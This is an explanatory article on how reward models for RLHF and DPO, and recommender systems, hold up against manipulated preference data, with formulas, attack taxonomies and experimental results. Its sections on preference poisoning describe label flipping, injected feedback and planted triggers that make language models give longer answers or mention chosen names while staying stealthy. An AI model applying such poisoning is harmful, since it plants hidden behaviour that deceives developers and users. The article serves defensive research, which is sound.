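# Robustness of reward models to manipulation of preference data

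## Reward models, stored judgements and what an attacker can change

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that gives numerical scores to an AI system's outputs. Developers fit it to human judgements, most often comparisons in which a person marks the better of two outputs. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

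Because the scores come from people's judgements, anyone who can alter some of the judgements can shift the scores. This problem existed before chatbots. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) describes how a seller can open several accounts at an online shop and use each one to praise their own product and mark down competitors. Many recommender systems of that period stored what each user had liked and made predictions by looking up the most similar users, without a reward model. Both these systems and reward models pool the judgements of many people, some of whom may be lying. They differ in how much one false judgement affects predictions about other cases, and the damage that a given number of false judgements can do depends heavily on this effect.

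### How developers collect comparisons

Annotators, the people who supply the judgements, may be paid workers or ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how companies collect judgements from both groups. A company that buys labels contracts with a data vendor, which delivers them in weekly batches, for example over six weeks. A company with a public chatbot can also show users two answers side by side and record their choice, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Paid annotators often rate their preference on a scale (five points with a tie in the middle, or eight without one), but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred before training. The split between human judgements and those made by other AI models in the preference data behind the leading models is not public.

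The preference data for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is among the better documented. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each task produced between 6 and 36. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

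### From comparisons to scores

Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to output y in reply to prompt x. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as the gap grows. Developers then look for the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). That comes to the same thing as minimising the loss

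$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{w})-r(x_i,y_i^{l})\big)$$

where y^w is the preferred output in each comparison, y^l the rejected one, and N the number of comparisons.

Suppose the model scores one answer at 2.0 and another at 0.8. The gap is 1.2, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is σ(1.2), or about 77%. If the recorded label favours the first answer, the comparison adds −log 0.77, or about 0.26, to the sum. If the label favours the second, whether the annotator chose it honestly or an attacker forged it, the comparison adds about 1.46, and training pushes the scores closer together instead of further apart.

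The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, so an attacker can only raise an output's score relative to other outputs. The scores come from a language model with one extra layer on top that produces a single number for the whole text. Ouyang and colleagues used a model with 6 billion parameters, and every comparison in the set updates the same parameters.

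### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is the AI system that developers train against the scores. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the policy π moves away from a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage of training. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones. The first effect matters more for manipulation, because the policy produces answers that no annotator compared,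 and errors in the scores of those answers count as much as errors on the labelled ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution. The best policy takes the reference probability of each output, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning this round gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

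$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two outputs for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the loss contains nothing but the probabilities of the two policies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{w}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{w}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{l}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{l}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

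β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward, and it ranks outputs as a reward model would. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, a gap of 1.2 would mean that training had raised the odds of the preferred answer against the other by a factor of e^12, about 163,000. A factor this large is less extreme than it looks, because whole answers have very small probabilities. Under DPO, a false label therefore changes the policy directly, and the same tests that detect a distorted reward model can be run on the implicit reward.

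### Looking up stored judgements

Memory-based aggregation dispenses with fitted scores. The system keeps every judged case, and its prediction for a new input x is the average label of the k most similar cases in the store, where N_k(x) stands for those k cases and s_i for the label of case i:

$$\hat{s}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} s_i$$

If k = 5 and four of the five nearest cases are labelled good (1) and one bad (0), the prediction is 0.8. The designer chooses how to measure similarity. For text, the measure could be the distance between numerical representations of two answers. In the recommender systems that Yan and Van Roy studied, a case was a user's whole history, and the system averaged what users with similar histories had thought of a product, sometimes giving the closest matches more weight.

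A reward model belongs to the opposite family, model-based aggregation, which fits parameters to all the data and predicts from them. One false label in a store changes a prediction by at most 1/k, and only for inputs that have the false case among their k neighbours. One false comparison in a reward model's training data shifts parameters that are used to compute every score, though usually by very little. The 1/k limit does not restrict how many inputs a false case can affect, so stored judgements are not necessarily the safer design. An attacker who adds cases can place them so that they are close neighbours of a great many inputs and push honest cases out of the k.

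### What an attacker can change

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For attacks on preference data, it helps to specify which changes the attacker can make, what they know, what they aim to achieve and what their budget is.

In label flipping, the most limited kind of attack, the attacker can reverse labels but cannot change the outputs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that this is the realistic case, since the developer normally picks the outputs and the annotator only chooses between them. The attacker might take an annotation job on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, bribe annotators, or put malware on their devices. In injection, the attacker adds new entries to the preference data. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025)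 has only the access of an ordinary user who gives feedback on a chatbot's answers. Some attackers can also rewrite the content. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, edited preferred answers to mention a chosen brand or politician. The attack in *DPOison-VL* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, alters the images but leaves every label as the annotator gave it, so a check of the labels alone would find nothing wrong.

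Wu and colleagues distinguish an attacker's knowledge of the data from their knowledge of the model. An attacker may know all the comparisons or only some, and may or may not know the network's architecture, giving four combinations. A hired annotator sees little beyond their own tasks, whereas anyone can download a public preference dataset and work out which labels would do the most damage. Theorists tend to assume the worst case, and Yan and Van Roy's guarantees cover manipulators who coordinate with one another and have seen every honest rating.

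An attacker may want to promote or demote a chosen output, as when a firm wants a competitor's product to rank lower, or to degrade the scores in general. The attacker may also plant a trigger, a feature of the prompt that causes bad behaviour in a system that otherwise behaves normally. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used questions beginning with "How" as a trigger for longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by length. An attacker can also target a whole policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats the attack on DPO as a search for the smallest set of label flips that brings the trained policy within a set distance of the attacker's target. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) poses the same minimisation problem for reward models.

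| Work | What changes | What the attacker knows | Aim | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Van Roy | New accounts with invented ratings | Possibly all honest ratings | Any distortion | A share of all accounts |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels | All or some of the data, with or without the architecture | Promote or demote chosen outputs | Up to 10% of labels |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | The whole dataset and an honest reward model's scores | Longer answers, always or after a trigger | 5% of comparisons |
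| Fu and colleagues | Prompts plus answers, or prompts plus labels | Part of the data | Mentions of a name, or worse answers, after a trigger | 3% or 5% of comparisons |

Researchers usually state the attacker's budget as a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added. Real attackers pay for accounts or people, and even one person can control a substantial share of the data. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors shared the work equally, one dishonest contractor would have controlled about 2.5% of the labels. Rankings complicate the count further, because moving the worst of nine answers to the top of a list takes one false judgement but reverses eight comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the comparisons in a ranking, which stops long lists from outweighing short ones and somewhat limits the effect of one such false judgement.

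### Manipulation, error and disagreement

Preference data contain many odd labels even without an attacker. Random errors, such as a tired annotator's slips, are the least worrying kind. If annotators reverse a share ε of labels at random, a true preference probability p becomes (1−ε)p + ε(1−p) in the data. With ε at 10%, the 77% of the earlier example falls to about 71%. Scores move closer together but keep their order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. An attacker would concentrate the same number of false labels on comparisons that involve one output, which can reverse that output's standing.

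Systematic bias in human labels does not average out. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery among the known faults of these labels, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that annotators may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Deliberate attacks can push in the same direction as these biases. An attacker who wants longer answers, as Wang and colleagues imagined, favours something honest annotators already tend to prefer.

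Honest disagreement among annotators is also common. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. With that much disagreement, an attack that flips 1% of labels can easily go unnoticed. Disagreement also means that there may be no single preference for the data to reveal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the pooled score as the product of an aggregation rule, which depends on whom the developer sampled and which loss they minimised, and warns that such a rule can reward people for reporting strategically. An annotator who exaggerates a sincere opinion to pull the average towards it is doing something between disagreement and manipulation.

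An image label can be checked by looking at the picture, but most preference labels allow no comparable check. Lambert points out that the preferred answer may itself be wrong, only less so than the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that manual screening cannot reliably pick out forged labels, because each could be someone's unusual but real opinion. Tasks with verifiable answers are the exception, since a program can catch a label that prefers a wrong solution to a mathematics problem over a right one.

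### Success and stealth

For a promotion attack on a reward model, Wu and colleagues define success as the probability that the target output c scores at least as high as another output y drawn from the same source as the training data, Pr[r(c) ≥ r(y)], which they estimate on a sample. Demotion attacks aim to make this probability small. Because a distorted score may not change what the final system does, Wang and colleagues also measured how often the policy gave a longer answer than a policy trained on honest labels.

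Fu and colleagues work with the policy throughout. Where the attacker wants a name mentioned, they compute

$$\text{attack success}=f^{\text{trigger}}-f^{\text{clean}},\qquad \text{stealth}=1-\big|f^{\text{no trigger}}-f^{\text{clean}}\big|$$

Each f is the share of answers that contain the name, measured for the poisoned policy with the trigger in the prompt, for an unpoisoned policy, and for the poisoned policy without the trigger. If those shares were 31%, 1% and 2%, attack success would be 30 points and stealth 99%. Without subtracting the unpoisoned share, a system that often mentions Tesla anyway would look compromised. For attacks that degrade quality, the average score from an independent reward model replaces these shares.

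High stealth in this sense means only that the system behaves normally when the trigger is absent. For attacks without a trigger, Wu and colleagues use a cruder test and count an attack as stealthy if the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not fall much. They suggest that even a drop of more than 10% need not arouse suspicion, given how often people disagree. That seems too lenient, because a developer who receives labels in weekly batches can compare one batch with the last. Whether the poisoned data itself looks suspicious is a separate question. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for planting conspicuous trigger words such as "SUDO", which a simple search of the prompts would find. Fu and colleagues' trigger was the sentence "What do you think?", which many honest users also type.

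## Recommender experiments with fake user profiles

Much of the early evidence on how many false judgements it takes to change a system's output comes from recommender systems. Starting in 2005, a group at DePaul University added fake accounts to sets of ratings and checked what the systems then recommended. They ran the same attacks on the same data against memory-based systems, which look up stored ratings, and model-based systems, which fit a model to them. In most of these comparisons, the model-based systems were harder to manipulate. Later researchers tailored fake accounts to a particular fitted model and found that a few dozen could be enough to change its recommendations.

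### What a fake profile contains

A profile is the list of ratings that one account has given. In a profile injection attack, the attacker opens accounts and fills each with invented ratings. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) divides the items in such a profile into groups. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote, and it gets the highest or lowest possible rating. Filler items, usually chosen at random for each profile, make the account resemble a real user's. Some attacks add selected items, which the attacker picks by hand and repeats in every profile. The attacker leaves all other items unrated.

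Fillers matter because a false rating affects a nearest-neighbour system's recommendation only if the fake account resembles the user receiving it. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues) describes several ways to achieve this similarity, which differ in how much the attacker has to know. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues) gives recipes for the bandwagon and segment attacks, both taken from earlier papers.

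| Attack | Filler ratings | Selected items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random values around the average of all ratings | None | The overall average and spread |
| Average | Random values around each item's own average | None | The average rating of each filler item |
| Bandwagon | As in the random attack | A few very popular items, at the top rating | Which items are popular |
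| Segment | The lowest rating | A few items that a chosen group likes, at the top rating | What that group likes |

The average attack needs more information than the random attack, but many sites publicly display average ratings. It also works with a small set of filler items, whereas a random attack usually needs a rating for every item in the catalogue. According to Williams and colleagues, the bandwagon attack does nearly as well as the average attack, and an attacker can prepare it from a list of bestsellers.

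The DePaul group illustrated the basic mechanism in several papers with a reader called Alice, who wants book recommendations, and an attacker called Eve, who wants to sell a book labelled Item6. The system measures similarity by correlation, which compares how two people's ratings rise and fall across the books that both have rated. In the version that Williams and colleagues give, Alice has rated four books and the database holds seven honest users and three fake ones. The profiles closest to hers are these:

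| Profile | Correlation with Alice | Rating of Item6 (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack1 | 1.00 | 5 |
| User6 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Attack3 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Attack2 | 0.89 | 5 |
| User2 | 0.76 | 2 |
| User3 | 0.72 | 1 |

Before the attack, User6 is the closest match, and a system that copies the nearest neighbour predicts that Alice would give Item6 a 2. Afterwards, Attack1 is closest and the prediction is 5. Averaging over more neighbours does not prevent the shift. With k = 3, the prediction still rises from (2 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 1.7, to (5 + 2 + 5)/3 = 4. Eve also did not need to copy Alice's profile exactly. When two people share only two rated books, their correlation is 1 or −1 unless one of them rated both books the same, so short profiles often look like perfect matches by chance.

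Some memory-based systems compare items instead of users. They predict Alice's rating of Item6 from her ratings of books with a similar pattern of ratings across all users. Burke and colleagues explain that these systems are harder to attack because Eve controls less of what they compare. She writes every rating in a fake user's profile, but she can only add to a book's existing ratings. In tests by Williams and colleagues, the item-based system withstood random and average attacks better than the user-based one, although both store raw ratings and look up neighbours. They aimed the segment attack at the item-based system. Every fake profile gives top ratings to the target and to the same few favourites, and the lowest rating to everything else, so the target's pattern of ratings comes to resemble that of the favourites.

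### Five algorithms under the same attacks

In *A Survey of Collaborative Recommendation and the Robustness of Model-Based Algorithms*, Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke (2008) compared user-based nearest neighbours with four model-based algorithms on MovieLens 100K, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They attacked 50 films and measured the hit ratio, the share of users whose ten recommended films included the attacked film.

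Attack size here is a percentage of the number of honest users, so a 15% attack on this dataset takes about 141 fake accounts. Under an average attack of that size, nearest neighbours recommended the target to nearly 80% of users, as did k-means, which sorts users into groups and predicts from each group's average. Principal component analysis (PCA), which compares users on a small number of underlying dimensions, recommended it to under 20%. Probabilistic latent semantic analysis (pLSA), which gives every user a degree of membership in several taste groups, recommended it to slightly over 5%, as did association rules, such as "people who liked these two films also liked that one".

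A segment attack needed far fewer accounts. With about nine fake accounts, or 1% of users, the nearest-neighbour recommender reached a hit ratio of nearly 80%. This is partly because the data is sparse. The average film in MovieLens 100K has ratings from about 59 of the 943 users, or 6%, so only one or two of twenty honest neighbours would have rated the target, while all nine fake accounts have. The fake accounts also share the segment's favourite films, which makes them similar to every user in the segment.

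The result for k-means shows that fitting a model does not automatically give protection. Two years earlier, *Model-Based Collaborative Filtering as a Defense Against Profile Injection Attacks* (Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig, 2006) had reported significant improvements over nearest neighbours for both k-means and pLSA. Against a large average attack, k-means hardly helped. Fake ratings can outnumber honest ones in a group just as they can in a neighbourhood. If a film has 59 honest ratings that average 3.6, the mean for the dataset, adding 141 ratings of 5 lifts its average to about 4.6. Splitting the users into groups leaves the ratio of fake to honest ratings roughly unchanged if the fake accounts spread over the groups, and average-attack profiles may well do so because they lie near the middle of the population.

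PCA probably does better because it discards much of an average-attack profile. Once the system has subtracted each film's mean rating, the profile's filler ratings are pure noise. PCA keeps only the main patterns in how tastes vary together, such as a liking for horror that comes with a dislike of musicals, and random noise contains little of these patterns. A fake account is therefore less likely to match a particular user by chance.

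The pLSA method assumes that ratings arise from hidden taste groups. Williams and colleagues write the joint probability of user u and item i as a sum over the groups z:

$$P(u,i)=\sum_{z}P(z)\,P(u\mid z)\,P(i\mid z)$$

Training picks the probabilities that maximise the sum of r_ui log P(u, i), where r_ui is u's rating of i. The system then assigns users to group z if their P(u|z) exceeds a threshold, averages the profiles in each group, and compares Alice with these averages. Fifty near-identical fake accounts can fill the whole neighbourhood in a nearest-neighbour system, but they take up only one place if pLSA puts them all in the same group.

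The same formula suggests why pLSA lost its advantage when the fake profiles had many filler ratings. At the maximum, P(u|z) satisfies

$$P(u\mid z)\;\propto\;\sum_{i} r_{ui}\,P(z\mid u,i)$$

so a user's weight in a group grows with the total of the ratings that the user contributes to it. The average MovieLens user has rated about 106 films. A fake user who rates half the catalogue has rated 841, about eight times as many, and can pass the threshold in several groups at once. Williams and colleagues counted it as a benefit that authoritative users have a broader influence on predictions, but an attacker can become authoritative simply by filling in more ratings. Long profiles work less well against nearest neighbours, because a correlation over many shared films is less likely to be high by luck. With enough fillers, Sandvig and colleagues found, both k-means and pLSA became worse than nearest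 neighbours.

The most extreme exception involved association rules, which did as well as pLSA against the average attack but reached a hit ratio of 100% under a 15% segment attack. The algorithm keeps a rule only if enough profiles contain all of its items. If each of the 141 fake profiles in an average attack has 90 random filler films, any given film appears with the target in about eight of them, which may be too few to support a rule. In a segment attack, every selected film appears with the target in all 141. The algorithm then learns the rule that people who like those films also like the target, and applies it to every user who likes them.

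Williams and colleagues studied the segment attack in more detail, with attacks aimed at horror fans, defined as users who had given 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They measured the shift in the target item's predicted rating instead of the hit ratio. For the horror fans, a 1% attack moved the item-based prediction by 0.6 on the five-point scale and the user-based prediction by more. The attack looked unremarkable when averaged over all users, so a developer who monitored only that average would have missed most of the damage. The pLSA system was especially robust to small attacks, and its shift stopped growing once the attack passed 5%.

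These experiments compare the algorithms fairly in that all of them faced the same data and the same kinds of attack. Williams and colleagues also tuned each attack to each algorithm by choosing the number of fillers that did the most damage. But the attacks were designed by reasoning about neighbour searches. Every design in the table above tries to make fake profiles resemble real users or make items resemble one another, and none exploits how k-means, PCA or pLSA fits its parameters. Williams and colleagues argued that a model minimises an attack's influence because the system does not use the fake profiles directly when it makes a recommendation. The profiles still shape the model, however, and an attacker who knows how the fitting works can choose ratings accordingly.

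### Attacks computed against matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation is a model-based method that many companies have used. It gives every user u and every item i a short list of numbers, the vectors x_u and y_i, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results. Training chooses the vectors that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i)}\big(r_{ui}-x_u^{\top}y_i\big)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|x_u\|^2+\sum_i\|y_i\|^2\Big)$$

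where the first sum runs over the known ratings and the λ term keeps the numbers small. As in a reward model, one set of fitted numbers serves many predictions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, used optimisation to choose the fake ratings. The attacker starts with random fake profiles and trains a copy of the recommender on the real and fake data together. The attacker then calculates how a small change in each fake rating would alter the trained vectors, and through them the predictions. Every fake rating is moved in the direction that most helps the attack, and the attacker retrains the copy and repeats the process until the ratings settle. The attack requires full knowledge of the data and the algorithm. Li and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a security analysis should cover the worst case and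 that attackers can often find out how a system works.

The central step of the calculation also shows how far one false rating reaches. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, derive it in a form that gives the following. If a fake user with vector z changes their rating w of item i slightly, and the user vectors stay fixed, the prediction for an honest user u changes by

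$$\frac{\partial \hat r_{ui}}{\partial w}=x_u^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{v\in\Omega^i}x_v x_v^{\top}+zz^{\top}\Big)^{-1}z$$

Here Ω^i is the set of honest users who have rated item i, and I is the identity matrix. The false rating changes the item's vector, so it affects the item's predicted rating for nearly every user, including those who have nothing in common with the fake user. The size and direction of the effect depend on how x_u matches z, so the predicted rating falls for users whose tastes are opposite to the fake user's. The attacker uses the filler ratings to move z close to the vectors of the users they want to reach.

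Honest ratings of the item enlarge the matrix in the brackets, which shrinks the effect. In the simplest case, where each vector is a single number and all of them and λ equal 1, the expression becomes 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of honest ratings. Raising one fake rating from 1 to 5 lifts the prediction by about 0.57 if five honest users have rated the item, and by about 0.07 if 59 have. In a nearest-neighbour system, by comparison, a false rating affects only the users who have the fake account among their k neighbours.

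Li and colleagues tested their method on the larger MovieLens 20M dataset, which covers 138,000 users and 27,000 films. One version had the fake users rate randomly chosen films and optimised only the ratings. It damaged overall accuracy the most, but a statistical test could distinguish the fake users' choice of films from that of real users. A second version, which balanced the attacker's aim against resemblance to normal users, passed that test and did slightly less damage. Both were more effective than fake profiles with random films and random ratings, but this is a weak baseline, since the DePaul group had already shown that average and segment attacks do much better than random ones.

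Fang and colleagues designed their attack specifically to get the target into users' top-ten lists. They built the fake users one at a time, with at most 20 fillers each. They also used an influence function, which estimates how a prediction would change if one rating were missing from the training data. With it they found the 400 real users who most affected the target's predictions, and they optimised the attack on those users alone. On Yelp data with 11,534 users, adding fake users equal to 0.5% of the total raised the hit ratio of a randomly chosen business from 0.15% to 22.6%. At 5%, the hit ratio was 68%. The attack was weaker when the attacker saw fewer of the ratings, but it still outperformed the method of Li and colleagues. At an attack size of 3%, the hit ratio reached 40% even after a trained detector had removed suspected fake accounts.

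Optimisation accounts for less of this damage than the headline figure suggests. To keep the fake accounts inconspicuous, Fang and colleagues replaced the calculated filler ratings with random values around each item's average, as in the old average attack, so optimisation only determines which items each fake user rates. They did not test an ordinary average attack. The version of Li and colleagues' attack that picks fillers at random reached 16.2% at the 0.5% size and 64% at the 5% size, so choosing the fillers well added about six percentage points at the smaller size and four at the larger.

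Sparse data seems to matter more. The Yelp dataset has about 20 ratings per business, and a 0.5% attack adds 58 accounts that all give the target the top score, nearly three times the number of honest ratings for a typical business. In MovieLens 100K, where films have 59 ratings on average, the same percentage would add five accounts. The percentage of all users is therefore a poor guide to damage when researchers compare datasets, and the Yelp results do not show that matrix factorisation is weaker than the pLSA system that Sandvig and colleagues tested.

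Fang and colleagues also used the same data to attack a recommender that makes random walks over the graph of who rated what. It works from the stored ratings and fits no user or item vectors, which allows a rough comparison with fitted models. With an attack designed for this system, 0.5% of fake users raised the hit ratio on Yelp to 15.1%, and 5% raised it to 57%, somewhat below the figures for matrix factorisation. On this evidence, the fitted model was no safer than the stored ratings when each faced an attack tailored to it. Optimisation also works against nearest-neighbour methods. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) formulates the attack as the same kind of optimisation problem.

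### Generated profiles and later comparisons

Such calculations require the attacker to know which algorithm the target system uses. Lin and colleagues designed AUSH, short for augmented shilling, for attackers who can see the ratings but not the recommender. It takes a real user's profile as a template, keeps a sample of that user's ratings as fillers, and uses a neural network to generate ratings for the selected items. A second network is trained to distinguish the resulting profiles from real ones, while the first is trained to produce profiles that the second classifies as real. The training objective also includes two competing terms. One rewards ratings close to those the template user gave, and the other rewards top ratings for the selected items, which bring the profile closer to the users who like them.

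The experiments added 50 fake profiles, about 5% of the users, to MovieLens 100K to attack four fitted recommenders. Two used matrix factorisation, one with a neural network in place of the simple product. The other two were autoencoders, networks that compress a list of ratings and reconstruct it with the gaps filled in. The table gives top-ten hit ratios for randomly chosen targets.

| Recommender | AUSH | Average attack | Random attack | Segment attack |
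|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 18.5% | 17.9% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Neural matrix factorisation | 17.0% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Autoencoder on users' ratings | 20.1% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Autoencoder on items' ratings | 9.9% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

A developer who had tested only the old attacks against the autoencoder on users' ratings would have estimated the damage at about 2%, but another attack with the same number of accounts reached 20%. Elsewhere in the table, the average attack, which needs no neural network, comes close to AUSH or does slightly better. The segment attack, which was very effective in the DePaul experiments, has little effect in this table. But on a set of Amazon ratings of car products, it got the target into the top ten for 21.7% of users of the first autoencoder, compared with 0.5% for AUSH. No attack in these tests was best against every system,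 so a ranking of algorithms by robustness depends heavily on which attacks the researchers tried.

Lin and colleagues also attacked films with at most one rating. Against plain matrix factorisation, AUSH's hit ratio rose from 18.5% to 50.6%, and a random attack did slightly better, at 52.8%. This fits the formula above, in which honest ratings dilute a false one. When almost nobody has rated an item, the attacker gains little from careful design.

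Differences in datasets, attack sizes and the attacker's knowledge make such studies hard to compare. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *RecAD*, therefore built a common software library and ran eight attacks on three datasets. On MovieLens-1M (5,950 users after filtering), 6.6% of users had the target in their top hundred recommendations before any attack. The random attack reduced this to 4.6% and the average attack to 4.0%, although both were meant to promote the target. This can happen, at least in matrix factorisation, when the fake users' vectors point away from those of most honest users. AUSH raised the share to 9.5%, although it had access to only 20% of the data and the older attacks had all of it. On Yelp, AUSH made no useful difference (6.2%, against 6.3% without an attack). On Amazon game ratings, it raised the share of users with the target in their top fifty from almost zero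 to 44%.

Researchers have since moved on to newer kinds of recommender. *IndirectAD* (2025) continues the work on promoting items, and *AlignPoison* (2026) targets generative recommenders, which produce the next item to recommend much as a language model produces the next word. Most of the controlled comparisons between stored and fitted judgements still rest on small datasets such as MovieLens 100K, which dates from the late 1990s. They also cover only the attacks that researchers chose to test. Establishing a limit that holds whatever the fake profiles contain requires a proof. Yan and Van Roy, for example, derived a bound on distortion and then checked it against Netflix ratings.

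Experiments can exaggerate the danger too. *Spattack* (2025), which studies recommenders trained without collecting users' data in one place, argues that earlier poisoning attacks generally have limited effect and rely on knowledge that real attackers seldom have. Some need the complete history of who rated what, which a company would normally keep private. This objection is weaker for reward models trained on public preference datasets.

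## Theory of stored judgements against averaged models

Yan and Van Roy proved a limit on the damage that any set of fake profiles can do to one class of recommender, and showed that the damage to a nearest-neighbour rule can exceed that limit. Later work on image classifiers proved that nearest-neighbour votes are hard to overturn. These results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the damage is measured differently. Yan and Van Roy average it over many predictions and let the attacker supply a share of the data. The later proofs guarantee that a single prediction won't change if the data contains up to a fixed number of false examples.

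### A limit on average distortion

Suppose that a share r of the accounts is fake. From the stored profiles, the algorithm learns a probability distribution over complete lists of ratings, in effect over types of user. Yan and Van Roy call an algorithm linear if the distribution that it learns from all the data is a weighted mix of those it would learn from the honest and the fake profiles separately:

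$$P_{\text{all}}=(1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}}+r\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

The algorithm predicts a user's next rating by conditioning this mix on the ratings the user has already given, so the weights change as the user rates more products. If the fake profiles would have predicted those ratings badly, they lose influence over the next prediction.

To measure distortion, Yan and Van Roy imagine a user whose ratings follow P_honest and who rates products one after another. Before each rating, they compare the predictions that the algorithm would make with and without the fake profiles, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average of these divergences over the user's first n ratings satisfies

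$$d_n\le\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

The proof uses the fact that, for any list of ratings, P_all is at least (1−r) times P_honest, because the fake part of the mix cannot be negative. The ratio P_honest/P_all is therefore at most 1/(1−r). The divergence between the two distributions is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most ln(1/(1−r)). The chain rule splits this divergence into one term for each product the user rates, so the average term over n products is at most ln(1/(1−r))/n.

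For ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predicted rating is at most √(d_n/2). With 10% fake profiles and 21 ratings, this bound is √(ln(1/0.9)/42), or about 0.05. When ratings are yes or no, accuracy also falls by at most this amount, so a system that was right 80% of the time would still be right at least about 75% of the time. If half the profiles were fake, the same bound would require 139 ratings.

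Yan and Van Roy suggest that a system could ask new users for 21 ratings before recommending anything. Their bound does not fully support this, because it averages over the first 21 predictions and does not by itself limit the error in the 22nd.

Averaging is a bigger weakness when an attacker cares about one product. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they offer no guarantee for any single product, and say they chose an average because manipulators' goals are unknown. Consider a linear algorithm that treats every profile as genuine. Suppose that 5% of honest users share a taste and all dislike a certain film, while 10% of all accounts are fake and copy that taste exactly, except that they praise the film. A user with this taste can rate a hundred other films, and those ratings will match the honest and fake profiles equally well. The fake profiles have a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 × 0.05 =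 0.045 for the honest ones, so the predicted chance that the user likes the film rises from zero to about 69%. The bound still holds because it averages over all honest users and all the films they rate. The segment attack in the DePaul experiments used much the same strategy.

### Why a nearest-neighbour rule can keep its error

In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, all honest users like every odd-numbered product and dislike every even-numbered one. The products come in pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), and each honest user has left some pairs unrated, with every possible combination of gaps occurring once. The attacker copies each honest profile and fills its gaps with the reverse of the true ratings, so half of all profiles are fake. The nearest-neighbour rule scores each stored profile by adding a point for each agreement with the current user and subtracting one for each disagreement.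 To predict a rating for a product, it averages the ratings from the top-scoring profiles that cover that product.

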